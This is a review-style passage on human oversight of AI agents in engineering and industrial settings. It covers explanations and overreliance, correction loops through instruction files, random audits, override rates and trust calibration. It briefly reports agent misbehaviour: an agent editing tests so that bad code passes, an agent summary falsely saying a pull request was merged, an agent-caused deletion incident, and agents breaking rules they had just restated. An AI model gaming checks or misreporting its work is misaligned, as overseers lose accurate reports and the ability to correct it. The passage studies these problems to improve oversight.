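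Participants rated chat slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the advice without looking at the data. If they are right, user ratings are a poor way to choose between explanations, because users will tend to rate the more fluent one higher.

Research on autonomous ships, which operators on shore supervise and sometimes steer, is similarly mixed. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. They report that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust, and that extra layers of transparency don't consistently improve awareness of the ship's situation. In one simulator study, spoken prompts helped novice navigators notice things and make decisions.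 But an operator may already have more sensor data than she can follow, and under one concept she would watch six ships, so she would have to divide her attention between the explanations and the radar. Zhang and colleagues propose software that adjusts the amount of explanation to the operator's workload and the risk, but most of the designs they cover are prototypes or simulations, with little evidence from ships in service.

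### What earlier experiments found, and what followed

Researchers initially expected that a person who could see the AI's reasons would catch its mistakes, and that the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested the second expectation by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

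Results did not differ significantly between experiments that included explanations and those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might spend less effort on explanations, but the finding doesn't fully support that advice. The experiments had different tasks and participants, and an average near zero can conceal explanations that help in some settings and do harm in others. Most of the experiments also predate current language models, and about 85 per cent of the results come from choices among fixed options. Results were better for tasks in which people create something, such as text, though there were too few of these to show a clear gain. Writing code with an agent is closer to these creative tasks, while approving a speed change is a choice between options.

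A better predictor of the combined result was whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another experiment with the same design, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. One plausible reason is that people who know birds can also tell when the AI has misidentified one, while people who can't recognise a fake review can't judge advice about it.

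Later experiments measured reliance more carefully and found that explanations did more to get people to accept AI advice than to help them notice its errors. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, explanations affected how often people switched to right advice but had no significant effect on how often they held firm against wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to right advice more often when explanations contained examples than when they listed important features. However, people who saw examples were worse at holding firm than those who saw no explanation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits.

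The same pattern appears with a recent language model. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right for about 75 per cent of them. With a written explanation, people followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent without one. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, but no group averaged more than 67 per cent, which is less than the roughly 75 per cent they would have scored by always following the model.

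Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. They followed the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, but disagreement did not change how often they followed it. Mishra and colleagues had designed the experiment so that the model was right equally often in both cases, which meant agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Relying more on advice when the verdicts agree may be sensible outside the experiment. Agreement between two independent sensors on a pump, for example, is usually good evidence, but ignoring a conflict between them would be a mistake.

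These results provide little evidence about skilled engineers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If explanations don't make people check the advice, the software can be designed to make them think before they can accept it, an approach called cognitive forcing. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs. In the decide-first design, people recorded a decision before the advice appeared and could then change it. In the other two, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second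 opinions among the few measures that have improved appropriate reliance. They found no effect for explanations based on examples or important features.

Deciding first isn't enough to make people keep their correct decisions, though. The participants in the drone experiment all gave a verdict before they used the chat, and most still gave up their correct ones. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people decide first, because researchers need the first decision to measure reliance. The usual findings about overreliance therefore describe people who had already formed a view. An operator who sees the agent's diagnosis from the start may rely on it even more.

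In the pump example, the planner could enter "inspect" or "wait" and one reason before seeing the agent's recommendation. The plant would then have the data to calculate both shares. Like having the operator diagnose every tenth easy fault herself, this keeps people in practice but takes time, and a planner with forty cases to get through may enter anything just to see the advice. It makes more sense to require a first decision only for costly cases and a random sample of the rest.

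### When an explanation is worth reading

Two conditions explain much of this mixed evidence. The first is that checking the explanation takes less work than redoing the task. If it doesn't, a busy person will either skip the check or ignore the advice. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help because they seldom let people verify the advice.

The second condition is that the person knows or can see something that the system doesn't. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all of an agent's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the agent, whichever is right more often, and no explanation could improve on that. The person doesn't need to be an expert. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to untrained people online, heat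 maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. Even without training, they could compare a marked spot with a picture of a good board.

Suppose an inspection system rejects a machined metal cover with a scratch on it, and a heat map marks a patch near one edge. The inspector needs two seconds to see whether the mark is a scratch, a hair or a reflection, whereas searching the whole surface would take her twenty. She may also know that a gasket sits on that edge, so even a shallow scratch will cause a leak, or that another part will hide the scratch. The heat map is useful here because it lets her check the mark quickly and apply what she knows about the part.

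The heat map is less useful when the system approves the cover and the map stays blank, because the inspector still has to search the whole surface, as she would without the system. The workers in Zug corrected nearly all of the system's mistakes, presumably including some missed defects, but a missing component is easier to notice than a hairline scratch. Heat maps may have another limit with X-rays. They can direct a radiologist to a shadow, but looking at the shadow doesn't settle whether it is a lesion. That may be why heat maps made radiologists more accepting of wrong predictions, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

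The paragraph defending a maintenance date does worse. Suppose the agent writes:

> I recommend replacing the bearing on 14 November. Vibration has risen steadily since August, similar bearings at this site have lasted about seven weeks from this point, and the date avoids the busiest production period.

The paragraph is clear and sounds expert. To check it, the planner would have to plot the vibration, work out which bearings count as similar, look up when each one failed and open the production schedule, which is most of the work of choosing the date herself. She is likely to read it, find nothing wrong and accept it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

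One quick test is to ask the agent to defend 28 November instead. If the new paragraph is just as convincing, neither paragraph is evidence for its date. The planner may still know something decisive, for example that the crew will open the pump on 7 November anyway to replace a valve. But she could have used that knowledge if the agent had given her only the date.

The agent's reasons are more useful when the engineer can check each one quickly. The screen could show the vibration curve with the alarm limit drawn across it, a list of the similar bearings with their makes and failure dates, and the production schedule with the proposed date marked. She might then see within a minute that all the bearings on the list came from another manufacturer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used an AI system's explanations more tended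 to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look at the evidence. It still suggests that reading the reasons and looking at the data are different habits, so engineers who are shown only the reasons may not check the data.

A list of evidence can also mislead if the agent chooses which bearings to show and leaves out the one that failed after two weeks. As with the list of an agent's changes, ordinary software should select the evidence by a fixed rule, such as including every bearing of that type from the past five years.

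## How corrections change what agents do next

In a feedback loop, people's corrections and the results of earlier decisions change later decisions. Suppose an agent diagnoses a worn bearing in a pump, then withdraws the diagnosis when an operator tells it that one of the pump's two vibration sensors is loose. If nobody stores that correction, the agent may make the same mistake on the next shift.

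Corrections can take effect at three speeds.

| | Within a task | Lasting guidance | Limits and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| Who supplies the correction | The person working with the agent | A reviewer, or anyone who proposes a change | The team or the vendor, from many cases or a serious incident |
| Where it is stored | The current session | Instruction file, specification, memory or test | Thresholds, access rights or the model itself |
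| Who checks it | The same person, by looking at the next result | A colleague who reviews the change | A named owner, on cases that played no part in the change |
| How to undo it | Another message | Restore the earlier text or test | Restore the earlier setting or model version |

The operator's message about the sensor changes only today's diagnosis. A reliability engineer could add a lasting instruction to compare both sensors before diagnosing a worn bearing, and a test that replays today's readings. If the agent still relies on loose sensors on other pumps, the plant could remove the agent's permission to order inspections when two sensors disagree. It would be a mistake to copy the operator's "ignore sensor B" into the lasting instructions, because it stops being good advice once the crew tightens the sensor.

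Reversing a correction leaves its earlier effects in place. If a team deletes a bad coding rule, the code that the agent wrote under it remains. Retraining is the hardest correction to undo, because a team usually can't remove the effect of one wrong label from a trained model. The team has to return to an earlier version, which also loses the good corrections made since.

### Instruction files and specifications

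Coding agents don't remember earlier reviews unless something supplies that information. Engineers usually put it in an instruction file in the project's repository, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file might give the command for running the tests and name the folders that the agent must leave alone. At the start of each session, the coding tool adds the file's text to what the model reads, without changing the model itself. Because the file is under version control, colleagues can review a new rule before it takes effect, see who added it, and restore the old text.

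*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes how engineers on a software platform at Microsoft turn code review corrections into rules for their agents. When an engineer accepts a review comment on an agent's code, she considers whether the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere. If so, she adds a rule to a file, along with its scope, the reason for it and a link to the comment. The team settles conflicts between rules through ordinary pull requests. In four weeks, the file grew from 5 to 18 general rules, plus a checklist that the agent works through before it submits code.

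A written specification records decisions about one piece of software. In spec-driven development, someone writes down what the software must do, then a plan and a list of tasks, before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) contrasts this with stating intent in a chat, where teammates can't review it and later agents can't read it. In the order system that needed an "expired" status, for example, the specification might not cover payments that arrive after expiry. If the agent guesses wrong, the engineer can correct the specification as well as the code, and an agent that rewrites the payment code next year will find the decision there.

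The wording of a correction can affect whether an agent follows it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which sets out 40 practices for writing specifications, reports that one team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. But "must" is still only an instruction, and an agent may ignore it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a range of controls, from instructions that an agent may or may not follow to mechanisms that it can't bypass. A test is a firm control only if the agent can't edit it, because otherwise the agent can change the test so that bad code passes.

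### Whether written guidance improves the work

There is little measured evidence about specifications. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, treat them as a contract between people and agents, but they rely mostly on practitioners' reports and say their account still needs testing. Instruction files have been tested more, with mixed results.

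*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of model and coding tool on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each combination tried each task with that file, with an agent-written file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 per cent, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). The agent-written files lowered it by 2 per cent, which could also be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Both kinds made the work more expensive, by about 19 per cent on average for the developers' files and 23 per cent for the agent-written ones, judging from the published costs per task.

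The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small tasks from 10 projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 17 per cent. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they looked at 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

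Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that such studies disagree because they use different agents. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found that it took more steps with an instruction file. In Khatri's own experiment, which had 288 runs on up to 17 tasks, Claude Code solved 53 per cent without the file and 56 per cent with it, while Codex went from 59 to 57 per cent. Most of the near misses Khatri examined came from errors of skill, such as a subtle bug in an optimisation, that no instruction file would have prevented. With so few tasks, however, the experiment had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

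In one project Khatri studied, the instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set about 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished sooner. This result comes from a handful of tasks, but it makes sense because an agent can't guess how long a test will take.

Longer instruction files aren't reliably better. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small software libraries from an instruction file alone, and tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Including all five kinds didn't reliably help. About 13 per cent of the versions built by GPT-5.4 passed every test, and none of those built by Gemma 4, a smaller model, did.

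These experiments mostly test whether the code works. Many corrections are about other things, such as how a team writes its logs or whether the agent deletes its temporary files, and a rule can be worth having even if it never changes a test result. To judge the feedback loop, researchers have to measure whether an agent stops doing what people corrected.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would follow preferences taken from corrections in real coding sessions. The models were given 19 new tasks to which 29 of those preferences applied, but the requests did not mention the preferences.

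| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, in its instructions | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in its instructions | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a stated scope and a check on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Even with a correction stored, agents sometimes repeated the rule in their plan and then broke it. Checking the work against the rule helped considerably, but agents still broke it in three cases out of ten. Zhou and colleagues then built a system that turns corrections into such rules. The system gives each rule a scope, revises it when later feedback changes it and removes it only when the user retracts it. Before using a check, the system tests it on examples of compliance and violation. The system broke fewer preferences than the alternatives in all six comparisons, although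 language models played the users.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty report better results at Microsoft. After the team added rules against nine kinds of mistake, none recurred. They count 74 exposures across only 11 sessions, because they treat every session after a rule was added as an exposure to that rule. But a session spent reviewing someone else's code or investigating an incident may have given the agent no chance to make the mistake. They also had no comparison group, so some of the mistakes might not have recurred even without the rules.

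### Verdicts from technicians and operators

Outside software engineering, a correction is often a judgement about whether an alert or answer is right. *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems* (2021) describes a simple version for X-ray inspection machines. Software checks for signs of a coming fault, and service specialists at a monitoring centre accept each alert or label it a false alarm. The labels are then used for retraining.

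At WEST, a fusion experiment in France, the staff who protect the machine use an assistant based on a language model and rate its answers positive, neutral or negative. *WEST advanced wall protection achievements toward long pulse operation* (2026) reports on four versions of the assistant. The share of answers rated positive or neutral rose to more than 70 per cent over the campaign, and negative ratings dropped markedly after the second version. Staff still rated 30 per cent of the latest version's answers as wrong, so the assistant only advises and is not connected to the protection or control systems. The team is improving the assistant by adding the experts' own analyses to its training data.

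The ratings are the best measure available because there is no agreed set of right answers to compare with. But they may also have risen because staff learned which questions suit the assistant.

In factory inspection, an engineer's correction can take effect at once. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a detector that stores small patches of images of good products and flags a new image if any part of it looks unlike all of them. When a quality engineer marks a flagged image as normal, the software adds that image's patches to the store. When the detector started with only ten good images per product, these corrections improved results for 12 of 15 product categories and closed a median of 66 per cent of the gap to a detector with a full set of training images.

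More corrections didn't always improve the detector. When it already had its full set of images, adding every patch from a falsely flagged image brought no gain or did harm in six categories. When Abbas and colleagues added only patches that differed enough from those already stored, just one category remained significantly worse. The problem was visible only in tests on images that nobody had corrected, because the detector had memorised the corrected ones and looked almost perfect on them. The engineer's verdicts were simulated from the right answers, so this experiment shows what perfect corrections can do, but a real inspector will sometimes be wrong.

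### The errors that nobody sees

All these loops depend on which cases people look at. At the X-ray monitoring centre, specialists judge alerts, so they can report a false alarm, but when the software misses a coming fault, they have no alert to judge. The selection problem is that people who review only the cases an agent flags or escalates don't see errors in the rest.

Corrections can make an agent worse while its record appears to improve. The pump agent described earlier caught 9 of 10 real faults in a year but also ordered 99 needless inspections. The crews report every healthy bearing they find, and the team responds by raising the alarm threshold. If the agent then catches 6 of 10 faults and orders 40 needless inspections, the share of visits that find a fault rises from 8 to 13 per cent. The agent looks better to anyone who judges it by the inspections it orders, but it now misses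 four faults a year instead of one.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) sets up a test of lending software that changes its own rules. Analysts review every case the software flags but only 5 per cent of those it clears, so their reviews reveal its false alarms but almost none of its misses. For this reason, a change is accepted only after it has been checked on a separate pool of cases.

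A plant can estimate the unseen errors with a random audit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and escalates 50, leaving 950 that no one reviews. An engineer picks 95 of these at random, checks them and finds 2 errors. The estimated total is:

950 × 2/95 = 20 errors

The estimate of 20 errors is based on only two observed errors, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to nearly 70. The auditor can also miss errors, and if she recognises only 80 per cent of those she examines, the estimate rises to 25. The audit is still informative, because if people had corrected 10 of the 50 escalated decisions and looked no further, they would have known about only a third of the estimated 30 errors.

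Even if an audit of 100 randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 28 errors among the 950, by the same calculation as for the ten passes in the aerospace trial.

The audited cases have to be random. If the engineer picks the ones that look odd, she may find more errors, but she can't use that number to estimate the overall error rate. But random audits are poor at finding rare faults. The French electricity company EDF has labelled 6,931 days of sensor data from its power stations, and only 376 contain an anomaly. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) warns that a detector built on such labels may favour kinds of fault that people have already seen. The detector's designers therefore also add artificial faults to normal data, though only kinds that somebody has thought of.

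### Corrections that make things worse

Three cases suggest that a correction isn't always an improvement, even when it comes from someone who knows the work.

The reviewer may be wrong. Suppose the pump agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 per cent right, while a technician judging the same cases gets 90 per cent right, and their errors are independent. The technician will be right and the agent wrong in 45 cases, and the reverse will be true in 95. If she overrides the agent whenever they disagree, about two in three of her corrections will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even a technician who is right 98 per cent of the time would be wrong in 28 per cent of her corrections. Someone who studies the agent's evidence before overriding it should do better.

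If an agent stores a wrong override, the mistake can affect many later decisions instead of one. For example, if an inspector marks a scratched part as normal and the detector stores the image patch showing the scratch, it may pass similar scratches later. Abbas and colleagues expect such mistakes to do the most harm when the store is small, which is also when corrections are most useful. When a technician gives a verdict on a bearing, the plant can wait until the crew has opened the bearing before using that verdict to change the agent.

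Two engineers may give an agent conflicting corrections. The team at Microsoft had one rule that code must always close certain resources after use, and another that it must never close a particular kind of network client. The engineers could check how the software behaves, and they limited the first rule to the cases where it was right. Facts can't settle other disagreements, such as when the production planner wants inspections to wait for the shutdown and the reliability engineer wants them within a week. If the agent follows whoever corrected it last, its behaviour will depend on who is on shift. The person with authority over inspections has to decide, and the agent should keep its current rule until she does.

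The most awkward case is an override that is right for a reason the agent can't see. For example, an agent correctly diagnoses a fault from vibration, but a planner rightly cancels Thursday's inspection because the only crane on site is in use elsewhere. If the software records this as a rejected diagnosis, the agent may learn that this level of vibration is harmless. The screen could offer three answers: "wrong diagnosis", "right, but not now" and "other". Only the first should count against the diagnosis, and the second should include a date for raising it again. *AURA* (2026), which presents an agent for finding faults in recommendation software, treats an engineer's dismissal of a finding as a normal outcome. This is sensible as long as the record also shows why the engineer dismissed it.

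### Why a low override rate is a poor target

An override rate is the share of an agent's recommendations that people reject or change. Managers like it because software can count it automatically. Some systems also use it to adjust their behaviour. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a project that feeds the acceptance rates of agents' pull requests (8 per cent in one group and 62 per cent in another) into a self-adjusting loop.

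Reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in how often their overrides are right. Two planners each overrode the agent in 9 of 100 inspection decisions, but planner A was right in only 3 of those overrides and planner B in 8. If a lower rate counts as better, a team that approves everything gets a perfect score of zero while letting every mistake through.

The acceptance rate can also change when the quality of the suggestions doesn't. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that developers accepted 4.9 per cent of an assistant's suggestions when it showed them immediately and 18.6 per cent when it waited for a better moment. The phases ran one after another and weren't randomised, but the paper attributes most of the increase to timing.

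If a manager rewards a low override rate, the easiest way for people to achieve it is to stop checking the agent's work. The rate is more useful as a sign of when to investigate. If overrides double in a week, for example, someone should read the reasons people gave. To find out whether the agent has improved, the plant needs to know how many overrides were right and how many errors the random audit found.

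### Incident reviews and near misses

The slowest loop often begins with an incident or a near miss. At Microsoft, 3 of the first 18 rules came from errors in live software. The rest came from reviewers, automatic checks and the agent's own analysis.

Suppose a technician on her rounds hears a pump grinding. The agent had rated its vibration as harmless, and the crew replaces the bearing a day before it would have failed. Nobody overrode the agent and the agent escalated nothing, so an override rate would never reflect the mistake. Only her report brings it into the loop. A review would then ask several questions:

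- What did the agent have in front of it, and why did it rate the vibration as harmless?
- Why did the conventional alarm stay silent?
- Which other pumps did the same version of the agent judge in the same way?
- Who will change the threshold or the access rights, and when will someone check that the change worked?

To stop an agent from repeating a mistake, engineers may need to change something outside the agent. LeadDev's *Designing human-agent engineering teams* (2026), an engineering manager's account, describes an agent whose morning summary said that a pull request had been merged, when it had been closed after a reviewer found a critical problem. The team carried on as if the work were done until a later review revealed the mistake. Correcting the summary would have fixed only one line, while having ordinary software copy the status from the repository would prevent the same mistake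 in every later summary. The article also warns that an agent will confidently repeat outdated steps from an old runbook, and the remedy is to update the runbook.

Changes at this level can protect people who never heard of the incident. After the PocketOS deletion, a new line in the firm's instruction file would have protected only that firm, and only if its agents followed it. Railway's longer recovery period covers every customer whose agent or employee sends the same command.

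Agents can help prepare a review by collecting the timeline and log entries. In one team LeadDev describes, the agent's summary was so thorough that the team spent the meeting going through it instead of discussing what they had learned. People also have to be willing to report problems. A technician who expects blame for a bearing she nearly missed may replace it and write "routine" on the form, and the agent will keep rating the same vibration as harmless.

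## How these arrangements affect trust in industrial decisions

While corrections change an agent, its results change how far engineers are willing to depend on it. Lee and See sort the information behind such trust into three kinds:

- Performance is what the agent does, for example how often it has caught a worn bearing.
- Process is how it works, including whether its method of diagnosis suits this pump.
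- Purpose is why its designers built it. An agent built to choose pumps for inspection may be a poor guide to how long a repair can wait.

Trust in an agent is fragile when it has only one basis, such as the agent's track record. If an operator knows only that the agent was right 50 times, she can't tell whether its first mistake was bad luck or the start of a pattern. If she also knows that it compares two sensors, she may trace the mistake to a loose bracket and trust the agent less on that pump only. It is harder to learn how a language model works than how a conventional controller does, because an engineer can read the controller's rules. The operator can still find out which data the agent used and which checks its work passed.

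More trust is an improvement only when people trust an agent too little. Lee and See want trust to match what the agent can do and to change as its capability changes. If somebody disconnects a sensor, the operator should trust the agent's diagnosis less until the crew reconnects the sensor.

### When trust and reliance differ

A planner may trust an agent to write a maintenance schedule and still write it herself, because explaining the job would take longer than doing it. Self-confidence also affects the decision. In 1994, Lee and Moray found that people running a simulated plant chose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. A technician who trusts an agent quite well, expecting it to be right 80 per cent of the time, will ignore it if she expects to be right 90 per cent of the time herself. A newcomer who doubts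 the agent and expects it to be right only 60 per cent of the time will still follow it if she puts her own chance of being right at 40 per cent.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more didn't necessarily depend on it more.

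People who tend to trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

### From transparency to better decisions

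The usual case for transparent agents runs like this:

1. Transparency helps people understand the agent.
2. People who understand it trust it more.
3. People who trust it use it more.
4. People who use it make better decisions.
5. So transparency leads to better decisions.

In simulations, transparency tends to improve understanding, but only if people read what the screen shows, and few will read a log of 300 tool calls.

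The link to trust is weaker. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems that don't generate text, and found a correlation of only about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust, which fits Chen and colleagues' view that transparency needn't raise trust.

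Trust can also rise without understanding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence rather than judging the explanation by its content.

Patton and Wickens found a low correlation between trust and use, which is only partial evidence against the idea that trusting an agent more leads people to use it more. The correlation compares different people, so a given operator may still use an agent more as her own trust in it grows.

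Using an agent more improves decisions only if, in the cases where a person defers to it, the agent is right more often than she would have been. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Even if every step held, the overall effect could be tiny. If each step affects only the next and all the relationships are linear, the correlation between transparency and good decisions is the product of the correlations of the steps. With 0.20 from transparency to trust and a generous 0.5 for each of the other two steps, the result is 0.05. An experiment would need about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

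Showing the engineer evidence she can check before deciding looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on changing her trust in the agent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a question-answering task, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The heat maps in the circuit-board factory probably worked the same way, since a worker could check a marked spot at a glance. Teams testing a new display should therefore count the errors people catch as well as ask how much they trust the agent.

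### What engineers in industry say they need

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. They classified each company by the most advanced practice that participants said it used in production work.

| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants, with at most light use of agents | 7 |
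| 2 | Agents own specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents delegate parts of a job to each other, under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a high-level intent | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. Participants described four barriers:

- Context: the knowledge an agent needs lies scattered across code, requirements, design documents and regulations, and there is more of it than a model can use at once.
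- Proprietary content: models do worse on a company's own programming languages, hardware tools and definitions, which they rarely met in training.
- Non-determinism and qualification: the same request can produce different results, and tests can't show that a result means what the engineer intended.
- Confidentiality: some data can't leave the premises, so companies run smaller local models that can do less.

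The barriers make each other worse. A company that keeps its data in-house for confidentiality may have to use a weaker model on the code least covered by models' training. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because the agents don't have all the information.

Qualification is documented evidence that a tool is fit for a stated use. One safety-regulated company at Level 2 had an experimental group of agents that broke malfunctions into scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements, leaving only the final evaluation to a person. The company couldn't use the system for safety work because nobody could document the limits of its behaviour. A participant explained that in such fields, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". The participant was asking for calibrated trust, which a persuasive explanation or a good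 average score wouldn't provide.

Companies still trusted people to check agents' work. All four Level 2 companies required at least one person to verify it, and a safety-regulated company required two evaluators for code review to reduce errors. The study doesn't report how many errors the second evaluator caught. The only Level 3 company had an easier starting point, with one cloud platform and little old software, but people still had to judge whether its agents' output made sense.

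Checking an agent's work can also take more time than the agent saves. Two participants at Level 1 companies said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than going through generated code line by line. Participants at another company, however, credited code-review agents with cutting the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) reports similar concerns from ten senior experts at four companies. Embedded software runs inside products such as vehicles and machines, and companies may have to support it for ten years or more. The experts didn't know how to certify agents whose models keep changing. One complained, "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM". If a fault appears ten years later, engineers can rebuild the program with the old compiler,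 but they may be unable to rerun the model that wrote the code.

That complaint applies mainly to models that a vendor hosts and can withdraw. A company can archive a model it runs on its own computers, as one of the 12 companies did partly for this reason, but that model is less capable than the vendor-hosted ones.

Trust also depends on whether the agent's work ends before the product goes into use. If an agent writes code for a brake controller, engineers can review, test and certify that code, and it will stay the same even if the agent produced it unpredictably. The pump agent makes new decisions every day, so testing its past output doesn't establish how it will behave next.

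ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, takes a related approach to tools. Engineers assess whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to catch the error later. If later checks are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. A team could use an agent without qualifying it on this basis, but would need evidence that the later checks work, because a tired reviewer who approves nearly everything, like most of the 1,053 testers, is not a reliable check.

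Both interview studies report what people say about their companies, and neither measured how engineers behaved. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. Both studies were also funded by Software Center, a partnership between Swedish universities and companies, so they may have drawn on some of the same firms. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected samples. But *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 109 software practitioners, also found that the most significant barrier was the tools' limited knowledge of the project.

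### Where operators can switch the system off

Many refineries and chemical plants use advanced process control, software that adjusts the targets of many ordinary controllers at once. Operators can usually turn it off, and plants track the share of time it stays on. This measures behaviour directly, but it can mislead. If a wary operator narrows the software's allowed temperature range from 180–200 degrees to 189–191, the log still shows the software as on all day, although it can barely change the temperature. Plants should also record how much room operators give the software to make adjustments.

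A low figure doesn't always mean that operators trust the software too little. If the crew has replaced a heat exchanger and nobody has updated the software's model of the process, the operator is right to turn the software off.

Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, describe a similar problem with AI that controls heating, ventilation and lighting. Flickering lights or temperature swings bring complaints, and operators often disable the system. The damage to trust persists after engineers correct the fault. Zech and colleagues draw on two of their own projects and claim no formal empirical method, so this is informed opinion and doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

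If they are right, trust affects how much energy a system can save. A controller that cuts energy use by 20 per cent saves only 8 per cent overall if operators leave it on 40 per cent of the time. One that cuts use by 12 per cent saves 10.8 per cent if they leave it on 90 per cent of the time, so the weaker controller is the better choice, at least until operators learn to trust the stronger one.

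Operators can also get a misleading impression of how well an agent performs. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, argue that in highly automated plants, people may have to step in only when the system fails. An operator might then see all 10 of an agent's failures in a year and none of its 990 successes. That evidence would give her good reason to distrust the agent, so the plant should also show her a fair sample of its routine work.

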